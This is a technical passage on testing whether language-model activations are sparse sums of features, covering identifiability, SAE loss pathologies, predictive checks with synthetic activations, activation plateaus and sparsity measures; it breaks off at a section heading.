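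Vision researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Edge-detecting filters give outputs near zero over most of a photograph and large outputs in a few places. For filters that ignore uniform brightness, the variation in contrast across a photograph predicts this high kurtosis well by itself, though some researchers had taken it as a sign that the filters were picking out interesting structure. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, found that scale mixtures could account for both the heavy tails of wavelet coefficients and the tendency of a coefficient's standard deviation to grow with the size of its neighbours. When they estimated the hidden scale and divided it out, the coefficients became approximately Gaussian. In later simulations by Wainwright and colleagues, changing only the function that produces the hidden scale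 turned nearly Gaussian coefficients into ones dominated by a few large values.

*Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) compares a spherically symmetric model with independent component analysis (ICA), which has preferred directions. ICA describes an image patch as a sum of statistically independent components, and on photographs it reliably learns small oriented edge detectors. These removed only about 3% more redundancy than randomly chosen decorrelating filters, even though they look like meaningful features. The spherically symmetric model, with two parameters and no preferred directions, fit the filter outputs significantly better than the ICA model did.

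This result means that a method can return sensible-looking directions every time on data that a model without directions describes better. It doesn't settle whether the sparse linear model is correct, because ICA here had no more components than dimensions, and oriented filters still gave a small advantage. A fair test on language models would likewise have to compare the predictions of both kinds of model.

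### When a sparse code is unique

The full distribution of activations may settle questions that the kurtosis of a single projection cannot, because a projection discards most of the information in an activation. This approach is limited by *identifiability*, since no amount of data can distinguish two models that produce exactly the same distribution of activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the search for features as an identifiability problem, where a model consists of a distribution over codes and a rule for turning codes into activations.

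If the coefficients are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them gives another set with the same distribution, so many different dictionaries explain the data equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this by assuming that at most one component is Gaussian, but its standard guarantee applies only when the data has at least as many dimensions as there are components.

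Unknown noise causes another ambiguity, which Squires and Ravikumar illustrate with two possible observations, u and v, that each occur half of the time. In one model, two equally common concepts produce u and v respectively, without noise. In another, concept A occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while concept B always produces v. Both models predict the same data, but observing v identifies the concept in the first model and leaves A and B equally likely in the second. Gaussian noise with a known covariance doesn't create this problem, but nobody knows the distribution of the noise term in the sparse linear model.

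Without noise, sparsity can make an activation's code unique even when there are more features than dimensions. The *spark* of a matrix F is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, every activation has at most one code with s or fewer nonzero entries. To see why, suppose two different codes a and b of this kind give the same activation. Then F(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2s nonzero entries, so 2s or fewer columns of F are linearly dependent. This contradicts the assumption that the spark is greater than 2s.

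The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent but all three sum to zero. A spark of 3 guarantees unique codes for s = 1 but not for s = 2, which fits the earlier example where $f_1 + f_2$ equals $-f_3$.

This argument assumes that F is known. For unknown dictionaries, Squires and Ravikumar also rederive the classical result that the distribution of activations determines the directions and coefficients, up to relabelling and rescaling, if the spark is above 2s and activations are noiseless sums of at most s features. Unlimited data would therefore satisfy the recovery claim, but only if the generation claim is already true. The result also requires the codes to cover all s-sparse combinations. For 60 active features out of 65,536, there are about 10²⁰⁷ possible sets, and the features in many of these sets would never occur together in real text.

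Klindt and colleagues argue that a network trained to classify its inputs will represent the variables behind those inputs linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover the variables, though not their order. They assume that the variables are sparse, that all of them matter for the task, and that the map from variables to activations is invertible. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the activations alone aren't enough to establish them.

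### Checking the spark of a trained decoder

SAE training doesn't constrain the decoder's spark, so Squires and Ravikumar propose checking after training whether it exceeds 2s. If it does, the fitted model is identifiable within the class of models that meet the same condition.

Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every matrix. Checking by brute force that a dictionary of 4,096 directions has unique codes with 40 active latents would require testing about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. A faster method uses the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between any two directions, because the spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound is usually far too low. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the spark is 4,097 with probability 1, so codes with up to 2,048 active features are unique. The largest cosine similarity is about 0.1, so the bound guarantees uniqueness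 for only up to five active features. Shi and colleagues note that certificates of this type can't guarantee uniqueness beyond a sparsity of order √d for any arrangement of the directions.

A more basic limitation is that the check does not use the activations. An untrained decoder with random weights passes it with the highest possible spark, so passing is not evidence that the activations are sparse sums or that training found the right directions. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when no model in the class matches the data.

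The spark also doesn't measure approximate ambiguity. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.999 are linearly independent, but replacing one with the other changes the feature's contribution by only 0.2% of its energy. Real SAEs leave much larger reconstruction errors, so both codes are about equally good in practice.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, a second encoder always exists that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents. Two training runs could therefore produce the same dictionary but different codes. The paper proposes a measurable condition that requires near-perpendicular directions only among latents that occur in pairs of observed codes. Two runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and codes if this condition holds, the reconstruction error is low, and the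 codes are diverse enough.

One way to estimate how well the condition holds is to take the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs for an activation and measure how far their directions are from perpendicular. For a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, the result was 0.183. Random directions would give about 79/768, or 0.10, so the directions of these latents overlap more than chance would predict.

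Nelson and colleagues also compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. On Pythia, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents had an intersection-over-union of only 0.40, so roughly 23 of the 40 active latents matched. Allowing negative coefficients raised this to about 31 of 40. A variant that also penalized overlap and used a stronger encoder had the lowest reconstruction error. It reached almost perfect agreement on artificial data that followed the model, but matched only about 22 of 40 latents on Pythia.

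Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement between seeds to optimization. They may be right, but the data could also be responsible. The variant still missed about 15% of the squared length of Pythia's activations, compared with 0.1% on the simplest artificial data. With an error that large, several different codes may be equally acceptable. The disagreement is evidence that at least one of the dictionaries didn't recover the hidden code, but it doesn't settle whether a sparse code generated the activations.

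### When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss

Even if the data determine the right dictionary, an SAE might not find it, because its training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity instead of the correct explanation. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example with two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each cloud has variance 1 in every direction. A sample is equally likely to come from either cloud, and one can tell which with more than 95% accuracy.

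The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards μ and the other towards −μ, and each fires for its own cloud. An SAE with only two latents approximately learns this dictionary when the sparsity weight λ is between 1 and 3. Training a larger SAE on a finite sample can't show whether it would also learn this dictionary from unlimited data, so the paper constructs one without training. It draws 1,000 encoder directions at random from the same two clouds, uses the normalized directions as the decoder, and gives every latent the same threshold. For each λ, the paper tunes only the encoder's overall scale.

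This random dictionary had a lower expected loss than the best two-latent solution at every λ tested, up to about 7, where the two-latent SAE fires on fewer than 2% of samples. When SAEs with many latents were trained on the data, they also used many latents instead of two.

The variances explain this. The total variance is 104, of which 100 comes from the round noise and 4 from the distance between the centres. Two latents along ±μ can only reconstruct variation along one line, which accounts for 5 of the 104 units. With 1,000 random directions, some will point roughly towards any given sample. At the largest encoder scale tried, about 16 latents fire for a typical sample, and by a rough calculation they remove about a quarter of the squared error. The objective rewards reducing this error even where it comes from noise.

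The noise in this example has 25 times the energy of the signal, whereas the sparse linear model assumes small noise, so the example doesn't show that SAEs fail when the model holds. But we don't know in advance how much of a real activation is noise in this sense, and we can't infer it from a good reconstruction score, because fitting the noise improves the score.

Squires and Ravikumar include mixtures of distinct Gaussians among their identifiable models, so fitting a two-Gaussian mixture to enough samples would recover both centres. Searching for heavy tails would miss them, because the distribution along μ has two humps and light tails, with an excess kurtosis of −1.28.

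*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* also reports a case from a real language model in which the objective favours one set of features over another. In each prompt, one named person gives something to another. SAEs trained on the queries of one attention head (the vectors it uses to look up earlier tokens) often learned a separate latent for nearly every recipient's name. For givers, they never learned more than 22 such latents, although the dataset has 216 names, even with 8,192 latents and a wide range of training settings. The recipients' components were only moderately larger than the givers'. When the researchers shrank the recipients' components, the SAEs learned fewer latents for recipients and more for givers.

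## Comparing real activations with activations sampled from the model

Generating activations from the model and comparing them with real ones tests the generation claim more directly than measuring reconstruction error. To generate an activation, one samples a few coefficients, adds up the corresponding directions, and adds noise. If every part of the sparse linear model is right, any differences between the generated set and the real set should be due to chance.

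### Checking a model against its own samples

Statisticians call this *model criticism*. After fitting a model to data y, one uses it to simulate *replicated data* $y^{rep}$, artificial data sets of the same size as the real one. One then picks a *test quantity* T, which can be any number that one can compute from a data set, and reports how often the replicated value is at least as large as the real one:

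$$p = P\big(T(y^{rep}) \ge T(y)\big)$$

Suppose someone counts the active latents at 1,000 token positions, finds an average of 20, and models the counts as Poisson draws with that mean. If the test quantity is the average count, p is near 0.5 because the model was fitted to match that average. Using the largest count instead shows that the model fails to reproduce positions with very many active latents. If one real position has 60, p is practically zero, since only about 3% of the simulated data sets contain a count above 40 and almost none contain a count as high as 60.

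Versions of the method differ in where the simulation's parameters come from. George Box (1980) drew them from the prior, which expresses what the modeller assumed before seeing the data. Guttman (1967) had proposed drawing them from the posterior, which also takes the data into account, and Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) did the same. Both versions are now routine. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, recommends the prior version for finding priors that are too strong, too weak or badly shaped. An SAE with an L1 penalty would fail a prior check because its implied prior produces no zeros.

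*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the posterior version to test quantities that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. Its motivating example was a brain scan with about six million gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. The test quantity was the squared difference between the actual and expected counts in each bin, divided by the expected count and summed over all bins. Under a correct model, this sum should be below about 23,000. The best-fitting image gave about 30,000, which clearly ruled the model out.

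A sum of 22,000 would have been harder to judge. Fitting a whole image to the data lowers the sum, so even a correct model should give a value well below 22,464, but no standard formula gives the size of the reduction. Simulation solves this by providing a reference distribution for the fitted model. An SAE has the same problem on a larger scale because it has hundreds of millions of weights. Gelman and his coauthors preferred the word "assessment" to "testing" because they wanted to find where a model and the data disagree instead of deciding whether the model is true.

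### Why the check needs fresh data

In the Poisson example, the average could not fail the check, because the same counts had determined the model's mean. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an example in which this double use of the data hides a very bad model. They fit a Gaussian with unknown mean and known variance σ² to n observations and use the average as the test quantity. If the prior is vague, the average of a replicated data set follows a Gaussian centred on the real average $\bar y$, with variance 2σ²/n. Half of this variance comes from uncertainty about the mean and half from sampling. Because the real average is at the centre, p is 0.5 for any data, even data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

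Their solution is the *holdout predictive check*. One fits the model to one part of the data, $y^{obs}$, and compares the replicates with another part, $y^{new}$:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{rep}) \ge T(y^{new}) \mid y^{obs}, y^{new}\big)$$

If the data really are Gaussian, the new average differs from the old one by an amount with variance 2σ²/n, just as the replicated averages do. The p-value is then *calibrated*, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so rejecting models with p below 0.05 will reject a correct model 5% of the time. With Cauchy data, the averages don't become more stable as n grows. For n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the Gaussian model implies a typical difference of 0.014 between the averages, but the two Cauchy averages differ by more than 2 half of the time, so the check almost always rejects the model.

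Moran and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, the holdout p-value is calibrated in large samples for any test quantity that is approximately normal. Earlier fixes still used the same data to fit and check the model, but rescaled the p-value to make it uniform. In the Gaussian example, the rescaled p-value is uniform for Cauchy data too, so the bad model still passes. The holdout check can also detect overfitting. In a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations, when the prior allowed very large coefficients, the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 while the holdout p-value fell towards zero.

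Holding out data makes the check less sensitive, and the p-value depends on how the data is split. Neither problem matters much for activations, since running the network on more text provides millions of new ones. But the split has to keep whole documents together, because splitting by token would put nearly identical activations on both sides.

In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman argues that the ordinary p-value doesn't always need to be calibrated, because it can be read directly as the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the real data. He prefers to make these checks with graphs. In his view, the need for calibration depends on whether the goal is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail. Exploring failures is more useful for SAEs, but it also requires test quantities that the fit hasn't already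 forced to agree between the real and replicated data.

### Building artificial activations from an SAE

The researcher has to supply the distribution over codes that an SAE lacks. A complete check could go as follows:

1. Divide the documents into three parts and train the SAE on the first.
2. Encode the second part and fit a distribution over codes. In the simplest choice, latent i fires with its observed rate $p_i$, independently of all the others, and takes a strength at random from those it had when it fired.
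3. Sample a code $z^{rep}$ from this distribution.
4. Rebuild an activation and add noise: $x^{rep} = W_{dec}\, z^{rep} + b_{dec} + \varepsilon^{rep}$.
5. Repeat until there are as many sampled activations as in the third part, and compute the same test quantities on both.

One can draw the noise from a Gaussian with the covariance of the SAE's reconstruction errors on the second part, or reuse those error vectors in random order. Noise of equal size in every direction is simpler but less realistic. In each case, the noise is independent of the code. But if the SAE's directions are slightly wrong, the resulting errors grow with the strength of the active features, so the correlation between error length and activation length is a useful test quantity.

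Some quantities, like the number of active latents, are computed from a code. For a sampled activation, one should get this code from the encoder, even though the code that generated the activation is known. The encoder might return a different code, so comparing the generating codes with the encoded real ones would count the encoder's mistakes as a failure of the model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves that some encoders make mistakes even for a very simple model, in which two latents are independently on or off and the noise is Gaussian. If the latents' directions overlap, no encoder that applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the correct probability that the first latent is on for every activation. This is because the second latent could also account for part of the activation, so the weight that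 each entry should get changes from one activation to the next.

### Which differences to look for

The table lists four useful test quantities with their values under independent firing.

| Test quantity | Under independent firing | Possible reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | Varies only as much as a sum of independent contributions | A scale that all latents share, or a dense component |
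| Co-firing of two latents | As often as their firing rates imply | Related features, or one feature split across several latents |
| Cosine similarity between active latents | Same as for latents drawn by firing rate alone | Related features with similar directions |
| Number of active latents | Variance no larger than the mean | Some tokens needing many more features than others |

A common measure of co-firing is the φ coefficient. If latents i and j fire together at a share $p_{ij}$ of positions, it is

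$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

If two latents each fire at one position in a thousand and are independent, they should fire together about once in a million positions. If they fire together 100 times in a million positions, φ is about 0.1.

Co-firing also depends on how the dictionary is trained. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty on latents that other directions can reconstruct, and reports less co-firing than in an ordinary SAE with the same average L0 of 64. The penalized SAE's reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so a high φ may reflect the dictionary rather than the network's features.

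*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.29 between latents that were active together in GPT-2 small. Cosine similarities between random directions in 768 dimensions would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. This suggests that latents with similar directions tend to fire together, although frequent latents could also have similar directions for other reasons. Comparing real activations with replicates with the same firing rates would separate these explanations.

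For the number of active latents, K, one can work out the independent prediction by hand. If the latents fire independently, their variances add up. With a mean of 60,

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 60 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 60$$

so the standard deviation is at most √60, or about 7.7. This holds for any dictionary size and any firing rates that add up to 60. An observed standard deviation clearly above 7.7 therefore rejects independence. A smaller one isn't automatically consistent with it, because latents that are almost always on lower the prediction. With 20 latents that are always active and 40 active ones from a large pool of rare latents, the predicted standard deviation is only 6.3.

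This test can detect dependence that is too weak to see in individual pairs of latents. Suppose half of the texts need 40 features per token on average and the other half need 80, and the features fire independently within each kind of text. The variance of the count K is then 60 + 20² = 460, so its standard deviation is 21. With 65,536 equally frequent latents, however, the average φ is only 0.0001. A million positions give a standard error of about 0.001 for a single φ, so no pair would look unusual. The variance of K includes the covariances of more than two billion pairs, so even very small correlations have a large effect on it.

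A TopK SAE activates exactly k latents at every position, so the standard deviation of this count is zero regardless of the data and can't test the model. Independently sampled codes would fail to match it only because they ignore the TopK rule. The test should instead sample codes with exactly k active latents and compare other quantities. BatchTopK, which *MetaSAEs* uses, fixes only the average count across a batch, so the count can vary between positions and its standard deviation is a meaningful test again.

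Few published data show how much the number of active latents varies between positions. Giglemiani and colleagues found about 21 active latents on average, with a narrow distribution. If latents were active independently, the standard deviation could be up to 4.6, so a narrow distribution may well be compatible with independence. But they looked only at activations that the SAE reconstructed well, which could have excluded positions with unusual counts.

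### How large the misfit is and where it comes from

With enough data, a predictive check will reject any model that isn't exactly right. Suppose independence predicts a standard deviation of 7.7 for the number of active latents, and the observed value is 8.0. With a million independent positions, the standard error is about 0.005, so the difference is more than 50 standard errors. Even if dependence between neighbouring tokens reduces the effective sample size a hundredfold, the difference is still more than 5 standard errors. An observed standard deviation of 21 would also give a p-value of practically zero, but only this larger misfit would matter for most purposes.

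A researcher should therefore report the size of each difference, for example as the ratio of the real value to the replicated value. Comparing two held-out sets of real activations gives a baseline, because it shows how large the differences are when there is no misfit.

A large misfit doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary is wrong. In the example with two kinds of text, the independence check would fail badly even if every direction were correct. Independence comes from the training objective, not the model's equation, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out. The usual sparsity penalties add up a separate term for each latent, which implies a prior over codes that is a product of independent factors. Rejecting independence rejects this prior, but not the idea of a sparse sum over an overcomplete dictionary. The dictionary could still be wrong,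 because correlated firing can lead an SAE to learn mixed directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations showed.

To find the source of a misfit, one can make the code distribution more realistic in stages. One could start with independent latents, then match the distribution of how many are active, and then match how often pairs are active together. The last stage would use the code of a real held-out activation unchanged and add only new noise. If the result still doesn't resemble real activations, the problem must be in the dictionary, the encoder or the noise rather than the code distribution. If it does resemble them, this is only weak evidence for the model, because the code was copied from a real activation.

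### Comparisons that don't need a chosen quantity

A model can pass every check that someone thought of and fail others. Kernel two-sample tests avoid the need to choose a particular property. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two vectors are, for example by $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2h^2)$ with a width h. For real activations x and x′ and sampled ones y and y′, the test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

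$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, a real activation is on average as similar to a sampled one as to another real one, so the three terms cancel. With the Gaussian kernel above, they cancel only if the two distributions are identical. To get a p-value, one pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a larger MMD than the original split.

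In theory this test detects every difference, but in thousands of dimensions it can need an enormous amount of data. For example, suppose we compare 4,096-dimensional activations with a Gaussian of the same covariance, where each activation has exactly 60 active features out of 65,536, with random signs and equal strengths. If we set h to the median distance between samples, as people often do, a rough calculation puts the sampling noise with a million samples from each distribution at more than a thousand times the true MMD². A kernel this wide responds mostly to differences in means and covariances, which are the same for these two distributions. A narrower kernel is more sensitive to other differences, but someone has to choose its width. Comparing projections onto the decoder directions may be more effective, since sparse features give those projections clearly heavy tails.

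Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, made a general comparison of this kind with a different measure. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step, on a billion residual-stream activations. They then computed the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated and 50,000 real activations:

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

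Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set. They took only one token per document, which avoids dependence between neighbouring tokens.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The SAE's reconstructions had a larger Fréchet distance from real activations than the diffusion model's samples did on both networks, even though the SAE started from real activations and the diffusion model from pure noise. But reconstructions are not samples from the sparse linear model, because they leave out the noise term. They therefore lack any variance that the SAE fails to capture, which increases the distance. Adding noise with the same covariance as the reconstruction errors might remove much of the gap. The Fréchet distance also depends only on means and covariances, so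 it can't test whether activations are sparse sums of features. A Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score as well as a second set of real activations, even though it contains no features. Both models also treat each token position separately, so neither could reproduce dependence between positions.

### A bag of latents in GPT-2

The network's response can serve as a test quantity, because it may differ between real and artificial activations. Giglemiani and colleagues used such responses to test whether real activations behave like a "bag of SAE latents", a combination of latents chosen without regard to how they relate to each other.

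They ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 ten-token prompts and took the last token's residual-stream activation just before the second layer. They moved this activation towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and measured how far the activation after the final layer moved from its original value. This distance typically grew slowly at first, then jumped, and they recorded the step where it rose most steeply. If the network responds to artificial targets as it does to real ones, the jumps should come at about the same steps.

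One kind of target was a real activation from another prompt, and another was a random vector from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE targets all started from the code of the base activation and kept its number of active latents and their strengths, but replaced the latents themselves:

- The plainest bag replaced them with random latents.
- A second version replaced each latent with one of the ten whose firing rates were closest to its own.
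- The structured version chose a new strongest latent from 100 with a similar firing rate, taking the one whose cosine similarity with the old strongest latent was closest to 0.42, the average between two real activations. It then chose the others so that their cosine similarities with the new strongest latent matched those in the original code.

The experiment compared the distributions of jumps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With 1,000 runs for each target, the statistic would exceed about 0.06 by chance 5% of the time if the underlying distributions were identical.

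| Target | Mean step of the jump | KS, steps of fixed length | KS, steps as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched Gaussian | 52 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with similar firing rates | 50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured: firing rate and cosines | 43 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, the plain bag of latents was almost as far from real activations as the Gaussian. Matching firing rates brought it a little closer, and also matching cosine similarities brought it much closer. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that a bag of latents can't explain real activations and that the relationships between latents matter.

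The last column weakens this conclusion. The targets were at different distances from the base activation, and more distant targets tend to produce later jumps. When every run covered the distance to its target in 100 equal steps, the structured version (0.22) did no better than random latents (0.19). The paper's text describes random latents as the worst of the three in this setting, but its numbers show the opposite. A version without the 0.42 rule for the strongest latent had the best score (0.17), though it scored worse with fixed steps (0.31). The strongest latent makes up about half of a code's total strength, so this rule probably helped mainly by placing artificial activations at a realistic distance from the base. All of these values are well above 0.06, so none of the recipes fully reproduced the real behaviour.

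### Plateaus around real activations

The experiment's second part gives better evidence against the bag of latents. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the network's output, so each real activation lies on an *activation plateau*. Giglemiani and colleagues started from real or artificial activations, moved towards a random activation, and recorded when the final activation had moved by a distance of 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Artificial activations with latents of similar firing rates had the steepest, and the structured artificial activations had plateaus about as steep as those of Gaussian vectors. Matching cosine similarities therefore removed only part of the difference.

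SAE reconstructions of real activations, which keep the real codes unchanged, also had plateaus. When they served as targets in the first experiment, the KS statistic was only 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with relative ones. Since the same dictionary produced nearly realistic behaviour with real codes and unrealistic behaviour with artificial ones, the error must come mostly from the choice of latents. The results rule out these particular code distributions, but not the dictionary. The structured recipe didn't closely reproduce the real distribution of cosine similarities, and no recipe matched which latents fire together. A sampler that matched both might do much better.

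*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that networks with random weights don't have plateaus, and that plateau boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Different plateaus seem to correspond to different meanings. An artificial activation may therefore lack a plateau because its combination of latents doesn't correspond to any text the network could have processed. Independent sampling would routinely produce such combinations, even with a perfect dictionary.

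### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

SAE reconstructions look less realistic in another experiment. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. He compared this with replacing each activation with a random vector as far from the activation as the reconstruction was. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

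Neither shortened activations nor errors reinforcing each other across positions accounted for the gap. Shortening an activation as much as an SAE with an L1 penalty does, without changing its direction, had almost no effect. The ratio stayed above 2 even when Gurnee replaced only a single token's activation. He concluded that SAE errors are systematic and that lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more faithful to the network.

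He also listed an explanation that would make the result unsurprising. A random error has equal variance in every direction, while the network may use some directions much more than others. If the network ignored half of the dimensions, for example, half of the squared length of a random error would have no effect. A commenter suggested that the result could count in favour of SAEs. An error along a few true feature directions would change those features noticeably, whereas a random error would change every feature slightly, and the network could suppress those small changes as noise. Gurnee replied that if this were the explanation, the effects would be consistently large, but they varied widely from token to token.

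Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the first explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They drew two vectors from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations and used the difference between them as the direction of the random error, which puts more of the error in directions where activations vary a lot. They confirmed the original gap for random errors with equal variance in all directions, but it mostly disappeared with the new baseline. Before the seventh layer, SAE errors and random errors had nearly the same effect. The agreement was less consistent at other layers, so the new baseline doesn't fully explain the gap.

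The corrected comparison removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors still affect the network about as much as a typical difference of the same length between activations. They therefore don't resemble the unstructured noise in the simplest sparse linear model, so replicates with equal noise in every direction would be unrealistic even if their codes were perfect.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in earlier experiments on sensitive directions, which applies to the first bag-of-latents experiment too. Moving from a base activation towards a target means adding the target and subtracting the base, and the subtraction alone has a large effect. When they instead moved along the difference between two other real activations, the effect was almost the same as for the difference between two Gaussian vectors. The gap between real and Gaussian targets in the earlier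 experiments may therefore be weak evidence about what real activations consist of.

### Sensitivity along single directions and mixtures

A newer experiment avoids this problem by comparing directions with mixtures of those directions. If a network computes with many overlapping features, it has to suppress interference between them while still responding to the features, so it should be more sensitive to a change along one feature than to a change of the same size spread over two. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction by rotating early-layer activations towards various directions until the effect near the end of the network passed a threshold.

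Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which two separate directions reach the threshold, and let α be the angle for a mixture with weights cos θ and sin θ. They fitted an exponent p (not a p-value) to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\theta}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\theta}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

With p = 2, the network responds to the mixture as it does to any other direction. The mixture needs a larger change when p is larger. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives $\sin\alpha / \sin\alpha_1 = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$.

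In the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for directions that separate contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 for the 33 most active latents of an SAE. Random directions and the main axes of variation both gave 2.03, and averaged differences between random pairs of real activations gave 2.05. This last control has the covariance of real activations, so it addresses the objection to the earlier baselines. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other language models.

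The effect is consistent but small. An exponent of 2.28 means that an even mixture of two SAE latents needs a change only about 4% larger than either latent alone. One reason could be that the SAE's latents only roughly approximate directions to which the network responds much more selectively. In a toy network with known features, the exponents were between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

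This is some evidence for the recovery claim, at least for very active latents, but it doesn't show that whole activations are sparse sums. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also arise without any fixed feature directions, if activations lie on a curved surface and the network pushes small deviations back towards it. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent can support a candidate direction but isn't enough to identify a feature.

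## Sparsity in language models compared with control data

As the round cloud of random points showed, a good score means little unless we know how data without sparse features would score. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made this comparison their main test of the sparse linear model. They fitted dictionaries to vectors from small language models and to artificial data, some of it sparse by construction and some not, and measured how sparse the codes were in each case.

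### Four measures of sparsity

Deng and colleagues used sparse coding instead of an SAE. Sparse coding has no encoder and searches for the code of each activation separately. For n activations, the search lowers the same loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty,

$$L = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \lVert x_j - F a_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_j \rVert_1 \right)$$

over a dictionary F of unit directions and non-negative codes $a_j$. It alternates between improving F by gradient descent and finding the codes greedily. The greedy step takes the direction with the largest inner product with the activation, sets its coefficient to that inner product minus λ/2, and subtracts its contribution. It repeats this until the next coefficient would no longer be positive.

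They compared four measures of the result. In the table, M is the largest coefficient in a code, averaged over all activations.

| Measure | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero count (L0) | $\frac1n \sum_j \lVert a_j \rVert_0$ | Counts tiny coefficients in full |
| Final loss | $L$ | Changes with the scale of the activations |
| Average coefficient norm | $\frac1n \sum_j \lVert a_j \rVert_1 \,/\, M$ | Ignores the reconstruction error |
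| Normalized loss | $L / (\lambda M)$ | Depends on the choice of λ |

Suppose two activations have the codes (4, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 0), the average squared error is 0.18, and λ is 0.3. The coefficients in each code add up to 6, and M is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the average coefficient norm is 6/3 = 2. The final loss is 0.18 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.98, and the normalized loss is 1.98/(0.3 × 3) = 2.2. The average nonzero count is 2.5. The coefficient norm, normalized loss and nonzero count would be equal if all nonzero coefficients had the same size and the reconstruction were perfect. Doubling the activations and λ quadruples the final loss but leaves the normalized loss at 2.2.

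The normalized loss always equals the average coefficient norm plus the average squared error divided by λM. Deng and colleagues set λ to about 10% of M where they were able to tune it, so errors add heavily to the loss. With K equal coefficients on nearly perpendicular directions, leaving 10% of the energy unexplained raises the normalized loss from K to about 2K.

### Tests on data with a known answer

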